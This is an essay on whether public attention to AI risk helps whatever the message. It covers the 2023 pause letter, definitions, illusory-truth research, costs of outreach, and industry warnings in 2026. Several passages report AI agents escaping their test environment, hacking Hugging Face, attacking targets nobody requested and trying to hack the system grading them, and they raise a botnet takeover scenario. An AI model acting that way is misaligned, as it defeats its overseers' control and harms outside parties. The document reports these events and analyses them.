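# Public attention to AI risk: whether more of it helps, whatever the message

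## The dispute and the terms it uses

Public attention to AI risk means people outside the field noticing claims that advanced artificial intelligence could do grave or irreversible harm. They come across these claims in news reports, open letters, books and campaign speeches. Most people who believe the claims want the public to hear them, but they disagree about how much simplification, or plain error, is acceptable to reach a bigger audience.

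That disagreement became public in spring 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. On launch day, Kahn (2023) reported in Fortune, more than 1,100 people had signed, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. AI risk was on front pages within days, and the number of signatures has since passed 31,000.

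People who already worried about AI then had to decide what to do with the sudden interest. Some wanted to accept every interview, because they thought newcomers would remember little beyond the headline anyway. Others feared that newcomers would remember the wrong part, so that a minister or a general who heard that AI would be powerful and dangerous might remember only "powerful". Neither side had much data on what people remember from a few minutes of television, so both were guessing. The letter was also easy to misunderstand. Its signatories wrote that they did not mean "a pause on AI development in general", only a step back from the race to ever-larger models, but a reader who saw just the word "pause" would have missed that.

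### Three versions of the claim

"Attention to AI risk is good" can mean three different things, and people slide between them.

It can mean that attention is good in itself, because the public has a right to take part in decisions that could transform or end its life. In the pause letter, the Future of Life Institute and its co-signers wrote that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, gave a reason of the same kind when he told Australia's ABC that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are", as reported by Vincent, in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*. Campaigners later turned the idea into a formal demand. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, set out a proposed ban on superintelligence with "strong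 public buy-in" as one of two conditions for lifting it. (The press release now carries a 2026 date; the campaign began in October 2025.)

It can also mean the attention-first view, that attention is good because of its effects, largely regardless of the quality of the message. Its holders expect that more people will hear of the danger, some will take it seriously, and experts will supply the details when politicians ask for them. The Center for AI Safety's organisers partly shared this view. In *Statement on AI Extinction*, the post that announced their one-sentence warning in May 2023, they hoped to move AI's existential risk further into the Overton window, the range of ideas that people can raise in politics and still be taken seriously. In DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), they said they kept the warning short to "open up discussion". Their position still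 falls short of "whatever the message", since a single sentence leaves little room for error.

On the quality-first view, attention helps only if people come away with a roughly correct understanding. Its proponents don't expect a television audience to follow an argument about how laboratories train models. They hope viewers will conclude that developers might fail to control a very capable system, not that chatbots secretly hate people or that the first country to build such a system wins.

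One person can hold more than one of these positions. Hendrycks's organisation gave both the right-to-know reason and the open-up-discussion reason for the same sentence in the same week. The two reasons are consistent, but quite different evidence bears on each, so it is hard to tell what would change a campaigner's mind.

The claim about rights is mainly a moral one, and no survey could settle it, though facts still have some bearing on it. If coverage frightened people and gave them no way to act, it would be odd to say they were taking part. Accuracy matters too, because someone whom a campaign has misled about the stakes has hardly had a proper say. So the appeal to rights probably does less to justify crude messages than it first seems to.

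The attention-first view is right only if coverage raises awareness, the rise outlasts the news cycle, crude messages work about as well as careful ones, and lawmakers respond in ways that make AI safer. Researchers can test some of this directly by randomly assigning people to read a crude article, a careful one or neither, then asking them weeks later what they remember and what they want done. The last step is much harder to test, because nobody can observe what would have happened in 2023 without the letter.

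The relevant evidence for the quality-first view is what people misunderstand after reading the coverage, and whether that changes what they ask of government. If confused and well-informed readers backed the same policies, that would seriously weaken the view. A documented case of a warning that led a government or an investor to speed up AI development would support it, but only if a clearer warning would have had a different result. If an accurate warning also leads people to speed up, the problem is attention itself, and better wording will not fix it.

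Real events also make comparisons over time harder to interpret. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) covered an open letter from industry staff that appeared about a week after OpenAI disclosed that two of its test models had escaped their test environment and hacked another company. If public worry had risen the following month, an analyst would have struggled to tell whether the letter or the break-in caused it.

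### Superintelligence, and the administration's "super intelligence"

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, gave an extreme example in autumn 2026 when he warned of a system "1,000 times smarter and more capable than humans in every field", according to the progressive news site Common Dreams. Campaigners' definitions vary. Hardin required only that a system outperform all humans at "most" cognitive tasks, while the preamble to the same campaign's statement, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, uses "essentially all". A machine could meet Hardin's definition and still fail at many things people do.

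Since September 2026 the US administration has used almost the same word for something much broader. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* describes how the change came about. On 22 September President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States should replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", because "artificial" made the technology "sound fake". The next day Tech Times' *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' Rebrand Creates A Bigger AI Problem* (2026) pointed out that the term was already in use. On 29 September Trump signed the executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in new documents.

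Trump's executive order uses "Super Intelligence" for exactly the technologies that US law already classed as artificial intelligence, according to the full text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* paraphrases the legal definition as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that humans set. A spam filter would seem to qualify. The definition may change, because Trump gave his science adviser 60 days, until late November, to propose a new statutory one.

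This makes public attention harder to measure. US searches for "super intelligence" roughly tripled at one point after the order, according to TechRadar's *Trump's super intelligence is rapidly catching up in the USA*, but the rise may not reflect any fear of uncontrollable machines. The problem is worse for polls. The word had no second official meaning in 2025, but a respondent asked in October 2026 about banning superintelligence may think of the chatbot on her phone and take the question to be about banning AI altogether. Pollsters can avoid most of this confusion by defining the term in the question. If they don't, any trend that runs through September 2026 is somewhat suspect.

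The new name may not soothe people as intended. Jean-Pierre Dubé, a professor of marketing at the University of Chicago, told AFP that if "artificial" is a frightening word, "super" sounds even more worrying, according to HotNews.ro's *De ce vrea de fapt Trump să se spună „super inteligență*. Simon Coghlan, who lectures on digital ethics at the University of Melbourne, doubts that the public will adopt the term, according to The Week's *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?*. Written as one word, "superintelligence" keeps its older sense.

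### The other terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The standard example comes from the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023): "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. A future in which people survive but can never again decide anything important for themselves would also count, and the pause letter's question about losing control of civilisation suggests this kind of outcome. A disaster that killed millions but from which societies recovered would not count.

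Awareness, concern and salience are easily confused. Awareness is knowing that someone has claimed a risk exists, and the best measure of it is what people name without prompting. A respondent who writes "AI" when asked what might wipe out humanity this century is aware. Concern is how worried people say they are when asked about a risk. A respondent may tick "very worried" next to AI on a list of dangers without having thought about it before seeing the list. Salience is how much an issue matters to people relative to other issues, for instance when they vote. If a voter tells a pollster that AI terrifies her but chooses her senator based on grocery prices, her concern is high but the issue has low salience for her, so a campaign that quotes only figures for concern tells us little about votes.

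Policy attention is the time and action that lawmakers and officials give an issue through hearings, speeches, bills and laws. One example is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. According to Common Dreams, the bill would prohibit superintelligent systems, pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist, and create a Cabinet-level agency to oversee the technology. The term doesn't imply that the action is wise or what campaigners want. Trump's renaming order is also policy attention and, like the bill, was a response to public unease. The Hindustan Times reports that the order was meant to improve AI's image amid a backlash over jobs and electricity prices.

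A frame is the angle from which a message presents an issue, such as jobs, children, rivalry with China or extinction. The pause letter contains four questions, each with a different frame: machines flooding the public with propaganda, machines taking jobs, nonhuman minds replacing humans, and the loss of control over civilisation. Two months later, the Center for AI Safety used only the extinction frame in its one-sentence statement. Some critics reject that frame. "The risk isn’t the software. It’s the technofascists," wrote the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, quoted in Common Dreams. Her frame is who holds power over the machines.

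Her objection is similar to the distraction hypothesis, the claim that talk of existential risk draws concern or policy away from AI's present harms. For example, a legislature might hold hearings on extinction and let a bill on biased hiring software lapse. The Center for AI Safety wanted attention for both kinds of danger, and its press release called action on the harms people already feel "crucial". Whether the public and its politicians can attend to both is an empirical question, which the good intentions of the people issuing the warning do not settle.

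### A short chronology

- 2014: Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, published *Superintelligence*, which took the worry about uncontrollable machine intelligence to a wide readership.
- March 2023: The Future of Life Institute released the pause letter, which bears the date 22 March and reached the press on the 29th.
- May 2023: The Center for AI Safety published its sentence on extinction with the signatures of Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.
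- October 2025: The Future of Life Institute launched its call for a prohibition on superintelligence, which Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported on the 22nd.
- July 2026: In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to pace automated AI development.
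- September 2026: A wave of warnings from inside the industry coincided with the Sanders–Casar bill and with Trump's change of vocabulary.

The requests have not grown steadily bolder. The first letter demanded an immediate halt, the extinction sentence contained no specific measure, the 2025 statement sought a ban on something nobody had yet built, and the 2026 employee letter called for preparations. This is partly because vaguer or milder texts attract more signatures. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz praised the 2026 text for leaving out the full scale of the danger, which let people sign who were unsure how large it was. Negotiation among signatories therefore helps shape the message before journalists report it to the public.

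### From speaker to developer

Several things have to happen before a warning about AI makes anyone safer. Journalists may cover the warning or ignore it. The coverage may change what people believe, politicians may act on that belief, and developers may then build AI differently because of a law or the prospect of one. A campaign can succeed at one step and fail at the next.

The signatories of the July 2026 letter wanted governments to develop the means of pacing AI. Mowshowitz stressed that they were asking governments to prepare, not to change the speed of development now. But Gold, writing for CNN, reported that they were urging the government to slow development, and the headline also described a slowdown. On the attention-first view, this inaccuracy matters little because the story reached a great many people, while on the quality-first view it does real harm because opponents can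 now attack a demand that the signatories never made. Mowshowitz complained that many were already doing so.

Public warnings can sometimes affect developers without first changing public opinion or the law. OpenAI and Anthropic told CNN almost immediately that they supported the idea of pacing, before coverage of the letter could have shifted public opinion or led to a law. The letter had reached the developers directly, perhaps because so many of the signatories worked for them. By then, the two companies had only made supportive statements, which required far less of them than holding back a model would.

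## Why any attention might be worth having

*Keep making AI safety news*, posted on the discussion forum LessWrong in the days after the pause letter of March 2023, bluntly stated the attention-first view by calling careful wording "much less important" than continued media coverage. Supporters soon argued that the public knows almost nothing about AI risk and will remember only the gist of what it hears. They said that hearing the gist repeatedly makes people take it more seriously, even when the reporter is trying to debunk it. Because news fades within days, they thought the number of appearances mattered more than how polished each one was. In their view, a single bad story does little harm among many good ones, and specialists can give the details later to any politician or engineer who asks. They admitted that clarity matters somewhat, and said they were least sure about sacrificing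 it for coverage.

Psychologists have studied the premise about repetition for decades, and it holds up fairly well. But it also weakens the argument's premise that bad stories do little harm.

### What people start with and what they keep

It was already an overstatement in 2023 to say that the public knew almost nothing about AI risk. Wilson, who campaigns for more public outreach on the subject, cites a survey of US adults that the research group Rethink Priorities ran that year. In it, 67% thought it at least moderately likely that AI would become more intelligent than people, and 22% thought it moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within 50 years. Yet 72% worried little or not at all. The pollsters prompted people with these ideas, so the answers don't measure awareness, but they suggest that many people accepted the starting points of the argument without feeling alarmed.

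Wilson's explanation is that people haven't grasped what smarter-than-human AI would imply. That may be right, although some respondents may doubt the danger or have more pressing worries. If it is right, it counts against the attention-first view, because one more headline won't give anyone the missing step in the argument, though an explanation might.

The premise that viewers remember only the gist is more plausible. Few would notice if a guest misdescribed a method of alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend), and fewer would remember the mistake a week later. But the advocates assumed viewers would remember the warning that AI could kill everyone, when they might remember only that AI is powerful.

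### Repetition and belief

People tend to believe a statement more if they have encountered it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *That's just like, your opinion, man* describes one of the first experiments, in which Hasher and colleagues had people judge a list of true and false statements. Two and four weeks later, the same people judged lists that mixed old statements with new ones, and they rated the old ones as more valid whether or not they were true. The usual explanation is that a familiar sentence is easier to process, and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth.

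A 2010 meta-analysis of 51 studies put the illusory truth effect at d = 0.50 for repeated statements against new ones, and at d = 0.39 for the same statements before and after repetition. (d measures a difference in standard deviations, and psychologists usually call 0.5 a medium effect.) Henderson, Westwood and Simons (2021), in *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect*, report these figures but doubt their precision. Twenty-three of the 51 studies gave no standard deviations, so the analysts had to borrow estimates from the others. Psychology journals also publish far more positive results than negative ones, which tends to inflate any average. Henderson and colleagues planned an updated meta-analysis but gave up because too many of the older papers left out the necessary numbers.

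Bowes and Fazio (2026) found a smaller effect in a more recent preregistered experiment, *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?* They showed 296 Americans 36 false statements, half trivia and half conspiracy theories, and asked how interesting each one was. Immediately afterwards, the participants rated the truth of those statements and of 36 new ones on a six-point scale. Repetition raised the average rating from 2.83 to 2.91 for conspiracy theories and from 2.80 to 2.95 for trivia. The difference was detectable, but the average participant remained on the disbelieving side of the scale.

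The claim that AI might kill everyone is more serious than trivia, and some listeners have already made up their minds about it. The nearest evidence comes from research on climate claims. In *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* (2024), Jiang, Schwarz and colleagues showed climate claims to people who accepted climate science, then had them rate those claims and unfamiliar ones 15 minutes later. Seeing a climate-sceptical claim once before raised its rating by about half a point on a six-point scale. Even the participants most alarmed about the climate showed the effect. They still believed the scientific claims more. In the larger experiment, though, repetition raised the average rating of the sceptical claims from 3.02 to about 3.65, just past the midpoint of the scale. The samples were small (47 and 110 people in the main analyses)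 and each person rated only a few sceptical claims, so the direction of the result is more trustworthy than its size.

Supporters of the attention-first view expected even debunking coverage to help. The evidence is mixed but on balance goes against them. In *Prior exposure increases perceived accuracy of fake news*, Pennycook, Cannon and Rand (2018) found that people who had seen a fake headline once rated it as more accurate, both in the same session and a week later. The effect held even when the headlines carried a warning that fact-checkers contested them.

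A television segment mocking AI doom is harder to overlook than a warning label, though. *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick, 2020) tested a closer case, in which people first meet a claim through its correction. In the first experiment, people who had seen only the correction reasoned slightly more in line with the false claim a week later than people who had seen nothing (5.40 against 5.06 on a scale from 0 to 10). In the second, larger experiment the gap vanished (4.99 against 5.01), and all three experiments together, with 1,718 participants, gave substantial evidence against a backfire effect. The correction did work at first, with people tested immediately scoring only 3.65, but that benefit was gone a week later. If AI coverage works the same way, a dismissive report helps campaigners less than they hoped and does less lasting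 damage than they might fear. However, the experiments used obscure factual claims labelled true or false, which are quite different from an argument about the future.

Corrections may backfire when readers distrust the person making them. *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* used stories likely to make people sceptical of the correction and found signs of a backfire in open-ended answers, but none on rating scales. Its example is a city spokesperson whose denial looks self-serving. An AI company that denies its product is dangerous might be in a similar position.

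Repetition also does less to make a claim believable when people first consider whether it's true. *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure* compared people who first rated headlines for interest with people who first rated them for truth. The first group later judged the repeated headlines more accurate than new ones, and the second group did not. Many people who hear "AI could kill us all" immediately ask whether it's true, so hearing it again may do little to convince them.

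### How quickly news fades

The advocates warned that even the biggest stories last a median of seven days. The figure comes from Axios' *What captured America's attention in 2018* (2019), a collaboration with Google Trends and the data-visualisation firm Schema. Owen (2019) explained for Harvard's Nieman Foundation that the seven days run from the start of unusual interest until Google searches died down, so the figure measures curiosity. Newspapers can keep covering a story after readers stop looking it up, and those readers may still believe what they found. Some subjects also last much longer. Axios picked out the migrant caravans as one that kept a consistent level of American attention.

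Even if news fades fast, campaigners have reason to consider whom they reach as well as how often they appear. According to EBSCO's *Illusory truth effect*, a statement's perceived truth rises most when people meet it for the second time. Later exposures add only small increments, even in an experiment with up to 27 repetitions. That favours reaching many audiences a few times each over saturating one. The advocates had partly anticipated this, since they thought a return visit to the same programme was worth less than a first visit to a new one.

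### Bad stories and late details

Advocates based their reassurance about bad stories on guesses that fewer than a quarter of news pieces would be hostile, and that fewer than a quarter of readers would react with hostility to a piece that wasn't. If both guesses were right, at least 56% of encounters would involve a fair report and a receptive reader. Advocates also expected little reflexive opposition, because AI was a technical subject and not part of anyone's political identity. That assumption was reasonable in spring 2023, but it is much weaker now that Sanders is sponsoring a bill to ban superintelligence and Trump is ordering federal agencies to celebrate the word "superintelligence".

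Journalists read each other and simplify in the same direction, so their errors don't cancel out as they would if they were random, with one outlet making AI sound too menacing and another too mundane. When many journalists make the same mistake, the public hears it repeatedly, and repetition makes false statements more believable as well as true ones (the illusory truth effect). An advocate who relies on repetition to make "AI could kill everyone" credible can't also assume that repeating "AI will decide who rules the world" will have no effect.

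An average across an audience can also hide the listener who matters most. A thousand television viewers who get the wrong idea will probably do nothing about it, but a single defence minister or venture capitalist might act on it.

Modest evidence supports the idea that details can come later. In Ecker and colleagues' second experiment, some participants saw a false claim and then a correction. A week later they scored 4.98, almost the same as people who had never seen the claim, while those who had seen only the claim scored 5.51. So a correction can undo a first impression, at least when it comes promptly and reaches the same person. But a politician who calls in experts a year after a frightening broadcast has had longer to build on the first impression, and has to choose which experts to call.

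### The wrong message, or too much of it

Critics in the 2023 debate worried about a few specific misunderstandings more than about inaccuracy in general. Someone who hears that AI will be powerful may decide to invest in it. Someone who hears that it will be powerful and dangerous, like nuclear weapons, may want their own country to have it first. A conscientious person who hears that nobody knows how to control it may conclude that conscientious people should build it before anyone else does. And someone who thinks ChatGPT itself is the threat may demand a ban on it, then stop listening when it doesn't kill anyone.

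The advocates thought these misreadings were unlikely because "AI could kill us all" is a simple message. One sympathiser wanted it even shorter so that it would get through Twitter and CNN intact. The critics answered that broadcasting a simple message can still be a terrible idea, for example if it names the viruses best suited to a terrorist attack. They also argued that earlier warnings had done harm, citing the AI companies founded by people worried about AI.

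The advocates thought 2023 was different because warnings were now reaching people far outside technology, and because ChatGPT had already shown everyone that AI was powerful. The second reason has become stronger since. By late 2026, hardly any investor or general needs a campaigner to tell them that AI matters, but a warning could still give them the sense of urgency that makes people race.

At least one critic saw additional attention as mildly harmful in itself, whatever its quality. On that view, an accurate interview does less harm than an inaccurate one but is still harmful. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, by contrast, wants people to understand the problem in some detail. Another critic complained that the advocates' reasoning would justify publicity for any cause whose supporters feel strongly about it, including the San Francisco Symphony. This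 seems less fair, since the advocates did base their argument on what is at stake if everyone dies.

A commenter replying in *Keep making AI safety news* preferred speaking the truth to getting coverage, and described the pressure on interviewees to play a part, such as an enemy of the AI laboratories or the holder of the most radical version of a view. This pressure takes effort to resist. If that's how interviews work, campaigners who accept all of them will drift towards a more extreme message without deciding to. This is one way that different campaigners' errors end up biased in the same direction.

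### A cent a view

People who fund outreach often argue that it is cheap enough to be worth doing even if most of it fails. Projects seeking money have estimated costs of about one US cent per view for an explainer video on AI risk and about ten cents per click for another campaign, with 5–6% of people sharing what they found. Fundraisers have a reason to present low figures, but a cent per view isn't absurd for online video.

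View counts can overstate how many people a video persuades. Some platforms count a view as soon as the video starts to play, and one person can account for several views. Recommendation systems also tend to show a video about AI doom to people who have watched others like it, so many viewers may already agree. To change their minds, viewers have to pay attention, find the claim credible and still find it credible some weeks later. If the aim is to change policy, they then have to act on it.

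Changing what people believe often doesn't change what they intend to do. In *Measuring the effects of misinformation exposure and beliefs on behavioural intentions*, people saw made-up headlines about COVID-19 vaccines either once or several times. Those who saw the anti-vaccine headlines repeatedly rated them as more accurate (d = 0.33), but their intentions to get vaccinated did not change to match.

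Suppose a donor spends $10,000 on a million views. If one viewer in a thousand comes away with a lasting new concern, that is 1,000 people at $10 each. If only one in a hundred thousand does, it is ten people at $1,000 each. The view count and the price per view are the same in both cases, so the donor can't use them to tell which one occurred.

Wilson came closer to measuring whether people changed their minds. One hundred Americans each read one of four short texts on catastrophic AI risk, for an average of three minutes. Afterward, about 79% reported more concern, 21% of all participants said they were "much more concerned", and about 80% reported more support for federal regulation. These numbers probably overstate the effect. Wilson had no control group, asked people to report their own change instead of measuring their concern before and after, and didn't check whether the concern lasted.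 Participants could easily guess the purpose of the questions, and 20 of them were Wilson's friends and family.

The study is still useful for comparing prices. Wilson paid $125.71 to recruit the other 80 readers, who each spent several minutes with an argument. That is about $1.57 per reader, more than 150 times the quoted price of a view. A fair test of whether the one-cent video persuades people would need a randomised trial with a later follow-up. Without one, a donor knows what the advertising costs but has very little evidence about persuasion.

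### A say in the risk

The arguments above concern what attention achieves. The appeal to rights doesn't depend on coverage having good effects, because it rests on the idea that people exposed to a risk should have a say in whether others run it. Sanders has complained that the public has had almost no input into AI, and that complaint would be just as strong if the companies' decisions turned out well.

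In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), the political scientist Robert Dahl set out what a democratic process requires. Citizens need a real chance to take part, votes that count equally, and control over which questions reach the agenda. They also need what Dahl called enlightened understanding, meaning an adequate and equal opportunity to work out, in the time available, which choice would serve their interests.

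Crude publicity meets Dahl's agenda requirement fairly well, since people can't demand a decision about a danger they've never heard of. It does less to meet his requirement for understanding. Dahl requires only that voters have an opportunity to learn, so a voter who ignores good explanations she could easily find has no complaint. But a voter who wants to learn has a serious one if every outlet she trusts tells her that ChatGPT itself is plotting against her. A badly informed debate therefore meets Dahl's standard only in part, but silence fails both requirements. This gives the attention-first side a real point against anyone who would rather wait until the public can get the full argument.

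The argument that people have a right to a say doesn't favor crude messages over careful ones, or even mass publicity over the alternatives. For difficult issues, Dahl himself suggested an assembly of perhaps a thousand randomly chosen citizens, who would study one question for about a year with advice from specialists. A campaigner who cares mainly about people's right to a say might do better to fund such an assembly than to buy another hundred million views.

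In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985), Dahl argued against leaving decisions about nuclear weapons to experts, as some people would prefer to do with AI risk. Technical knowledge, he argued, gives nobody special authority over moral questions, and how much danger a society should accept in return for some benefit is largely a moral question. A harder problem for the case for public attention is that the danger crosses borders. If advanced AI could kill everyone, Kenyans have as much at stake as Californians, but more news coverage in America would not let Kenyans vote for members of Congress.

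### Mill and the correction of error

An advocate could reply that a debate that starts badly may still end well, because open argument exposes mistakes. John Stuart Mill made the classic case for this in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that an opinion the majority wants to suppress may be wholly or partly true, and that even if it is false, arguing against it keeps people from forgetting why they believe what they do. Applied to AI, this suggests that people should debate even crude warnings and crude dismissals in public.

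Mill, however, was arguing against silencing people, and hardly anyone in this dispute wants to silence crude warnings. The quality-first side asks speakers to restrain themselves, and Mill had some sympathy with that. He wanted the law to leave dishonest arguers alone, but he counted it among the gravest offences in debate "to suppress facts or arguments, to misstate the elements of the case".

Mill also didn't think that truth wins automatically. He thought facts have no effect unless they are put before people, and that people need to hear each position from someone who actually holds it. He expected little improvement in committed partisans, and thought the benefit goes to the "calmer and more disinterested bystander" who listens to both sides. In a four-minute interview, that bystander hears one side and a sceptical presenter.

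The experiments on repetition are a further difficulty, because Mill's process depends on people changing their minds for reasons. Participants in Jiang and colleagues' study gave more credence to repeated climate-sceptical claims, though they had heard no new reason to believe them. Mill knew about the problem, and complained of pleasant falsehoods that people "repeat after one another till they pass into commonplaces". *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure* suggests that it helps to prompt people to ask whether a claim is true when they first meet it. A long debate between opponents might do that, but a stream of short clips probably won't.

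Mill also wrote that people need both discussion and experience to correct their mistakes, with discussion showing how to interpret the experience. A town debating a dam can learn from whether other dams held or failed. Nobody can learn from human extinction afterwards, so people have to judge that risk from argument and from smaller failures, such as the OpenAI test models that escaped in summer 2026 and hacked another company. People who accept the same facts about that incident still disagree over whether it was a first sign of lost control or an ordinary security failure.

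## Who puts AI risk in the news, and what they gain

The public knows whose models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because OpenAI announced it. Much of the news about AI risk starts with the companies that build the systems or with their employees, who know things that outsiders can't find out alone. The companies also have products to sell and rivals to beat, so critics have long suspected that alarm helps their business.

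### How a warning becomes a story

Journalists need a new event to write about a risk, because a danger that hasn't changed isn't news, and company disclosures provide such events. About a week after OpenAI's announcement in summer 2026, Anthropic made a similar one about its own models, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Meta soon also acknowledged a hack by its own AI tools, CBS News reported in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*.

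News of a product launch can also carry a warning. According to The Indian Express's *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, OpenAI paused training on its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, for a little over two weeks before giving a limited set of users access. Readers who learn of the pause and the product together may conclude that the model is dangerous or that it is very good.

Executives sometimes prompt the coverage themselves. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave Axios a 38-page essay on the dangers of AI before he published it. Axios responded with *Behind the Curtain* (2026), a story headlined as Anthropic's warning to the world. Quartz read the essay partly as "a positioning statement".

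Open letters give journalists famous names and a growing number of signatures to report. By September, CBS News was reporting more than 1,300 signatures on the employees' letter of July 2026. Such letters often come from paid campaigns. Nonprofits with paid staff organised the appeals of 2023 and 2025, which journalists then covered for free, so the price of an advert is a poor guide to what publicity costs.

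### The warnings of September 2026

On Tuesday 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", and Fortune reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

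According to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate under competitive pressure, though he didn't call it fake. His reason was that researchers who see the hazards carry on because they believe a rival would move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies shouldn't make this decision alone. Khaleej Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that he was optimistic about coordination, though he said preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on improving models.

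The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was right. He personally put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. He said Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to have one. He rated the risk from existing models as "low", according to Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?*, but CBS News's headline left that out.

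Some accounts were wrong. Chen (2026), in *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, credited Hubinger's estimate to Coxon and made the deadline about six years earlier, apparently by merging it with Coxon's remark that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The result is much more alarming than what either man wrote. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* erred in the other direction. It placed the Hugging Face attack inside a joint project between OpenAI and Hugging Face, but Hugging Face was the victim of the attack, not a partner.

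Even people who quoted the estimate correctly criticized it. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Jake Gold (2026) objected that most people hear "10%" from an alignment lead as an expert estimate, although nobody has a track record of predicting AI-caused extinction. That's a fair complaint about how people interpret the number. But Hubinger did label it as his own view, and by giving a number he at least showed how worried he is, since a person might say "AI could kill us all" whether they put the chance at one in ten or one in a million.

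On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked the whole AI industry to slow down. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI systems increasingly helped to build their successors. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that graded them. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

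Amodei proposed that frontier AI companies give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and committed Anthropic to doing so at once. He also wanted AI companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law stood in the way. He wanted democratic governments to seek agreements with authoritarian ones. He said that pacing progress didn't mean halting training. He also thought the pause proposed in 2023 had made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them.

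Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, within hours and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", but added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also expressed support. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta thought competition and legal liability already gave each company enough reason to be careful. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that AI runs on, put the chance of the world ending in 2030 at "0%", quoted in TimesLIVE's *Tech leaders and governments split over ‘AI doom’ fears* (2026). President Trump called fears of AI destroying the world a "hoax".

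Altman agreed with Amodei less than it seemed. He wrote that pacing did not mean stopping. On 15 September, at a conference where Amodei and Huang also spoke, Altman warned against companies slowing down only if their rivals do, according to Huxiu's *三位AI巨头CEO同台辩论* (2026). Amodei's plan depends heavily on coordination, so Altman, his main supporter, had reservations about a central part of it.

### What journalists write about

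Older data suggest that extinction usually gets a small share of AI news, even if it can seem to dominate in a month like that. For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos collected English-language articles from January 2022 to October 2024 through GDELT, a database of online news. Largely because of paywalls, they could obtain the text from only about a quarter of the links they tried, which left 42,853 articles from 27 countries. Using GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, they identified 32,439 articles that described some effect of AI and 16,312 that described a harmful one.

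Of the articles on harms, 50.6% covered societal risks such as job losses and political manipulation, and 32.9% covered legal problems such as discrimination and breaches of privacy. An article could count in several categories. Existential risk appeared in 7.24%, or about 1,180 articles, which is under 3% of everything the researchers collected. Coverage was highest in Europe and the Middle East and lowest in Africa.

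The 7% figure is rough. Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 harms by hand and agreed almost perfectly with each other, but GPT-4o agreed with them much less. Its F1 score, which combines the share of relevant items it found with the share of its picks that were right, was 0.60 out of 1. The researchers dropped the categories GPT-4o handled worst and kept six, including existential risk. The count also gives a passing mention the same weight as a front-page feature.

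Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, used the same database and period to study six countries, and sorted harms into seven categories from a list compiled at MIT. GPT-4o did better here, scoring 0.90 on 300 hand-sorted harms. Socioeconomic and environmental risks appeared in 44.6% of South African articles on harms and 25.1% of Israeli ones. Coverage of malicious use ranged from 31.1% in American outlets to 38.6% in Australian ones.

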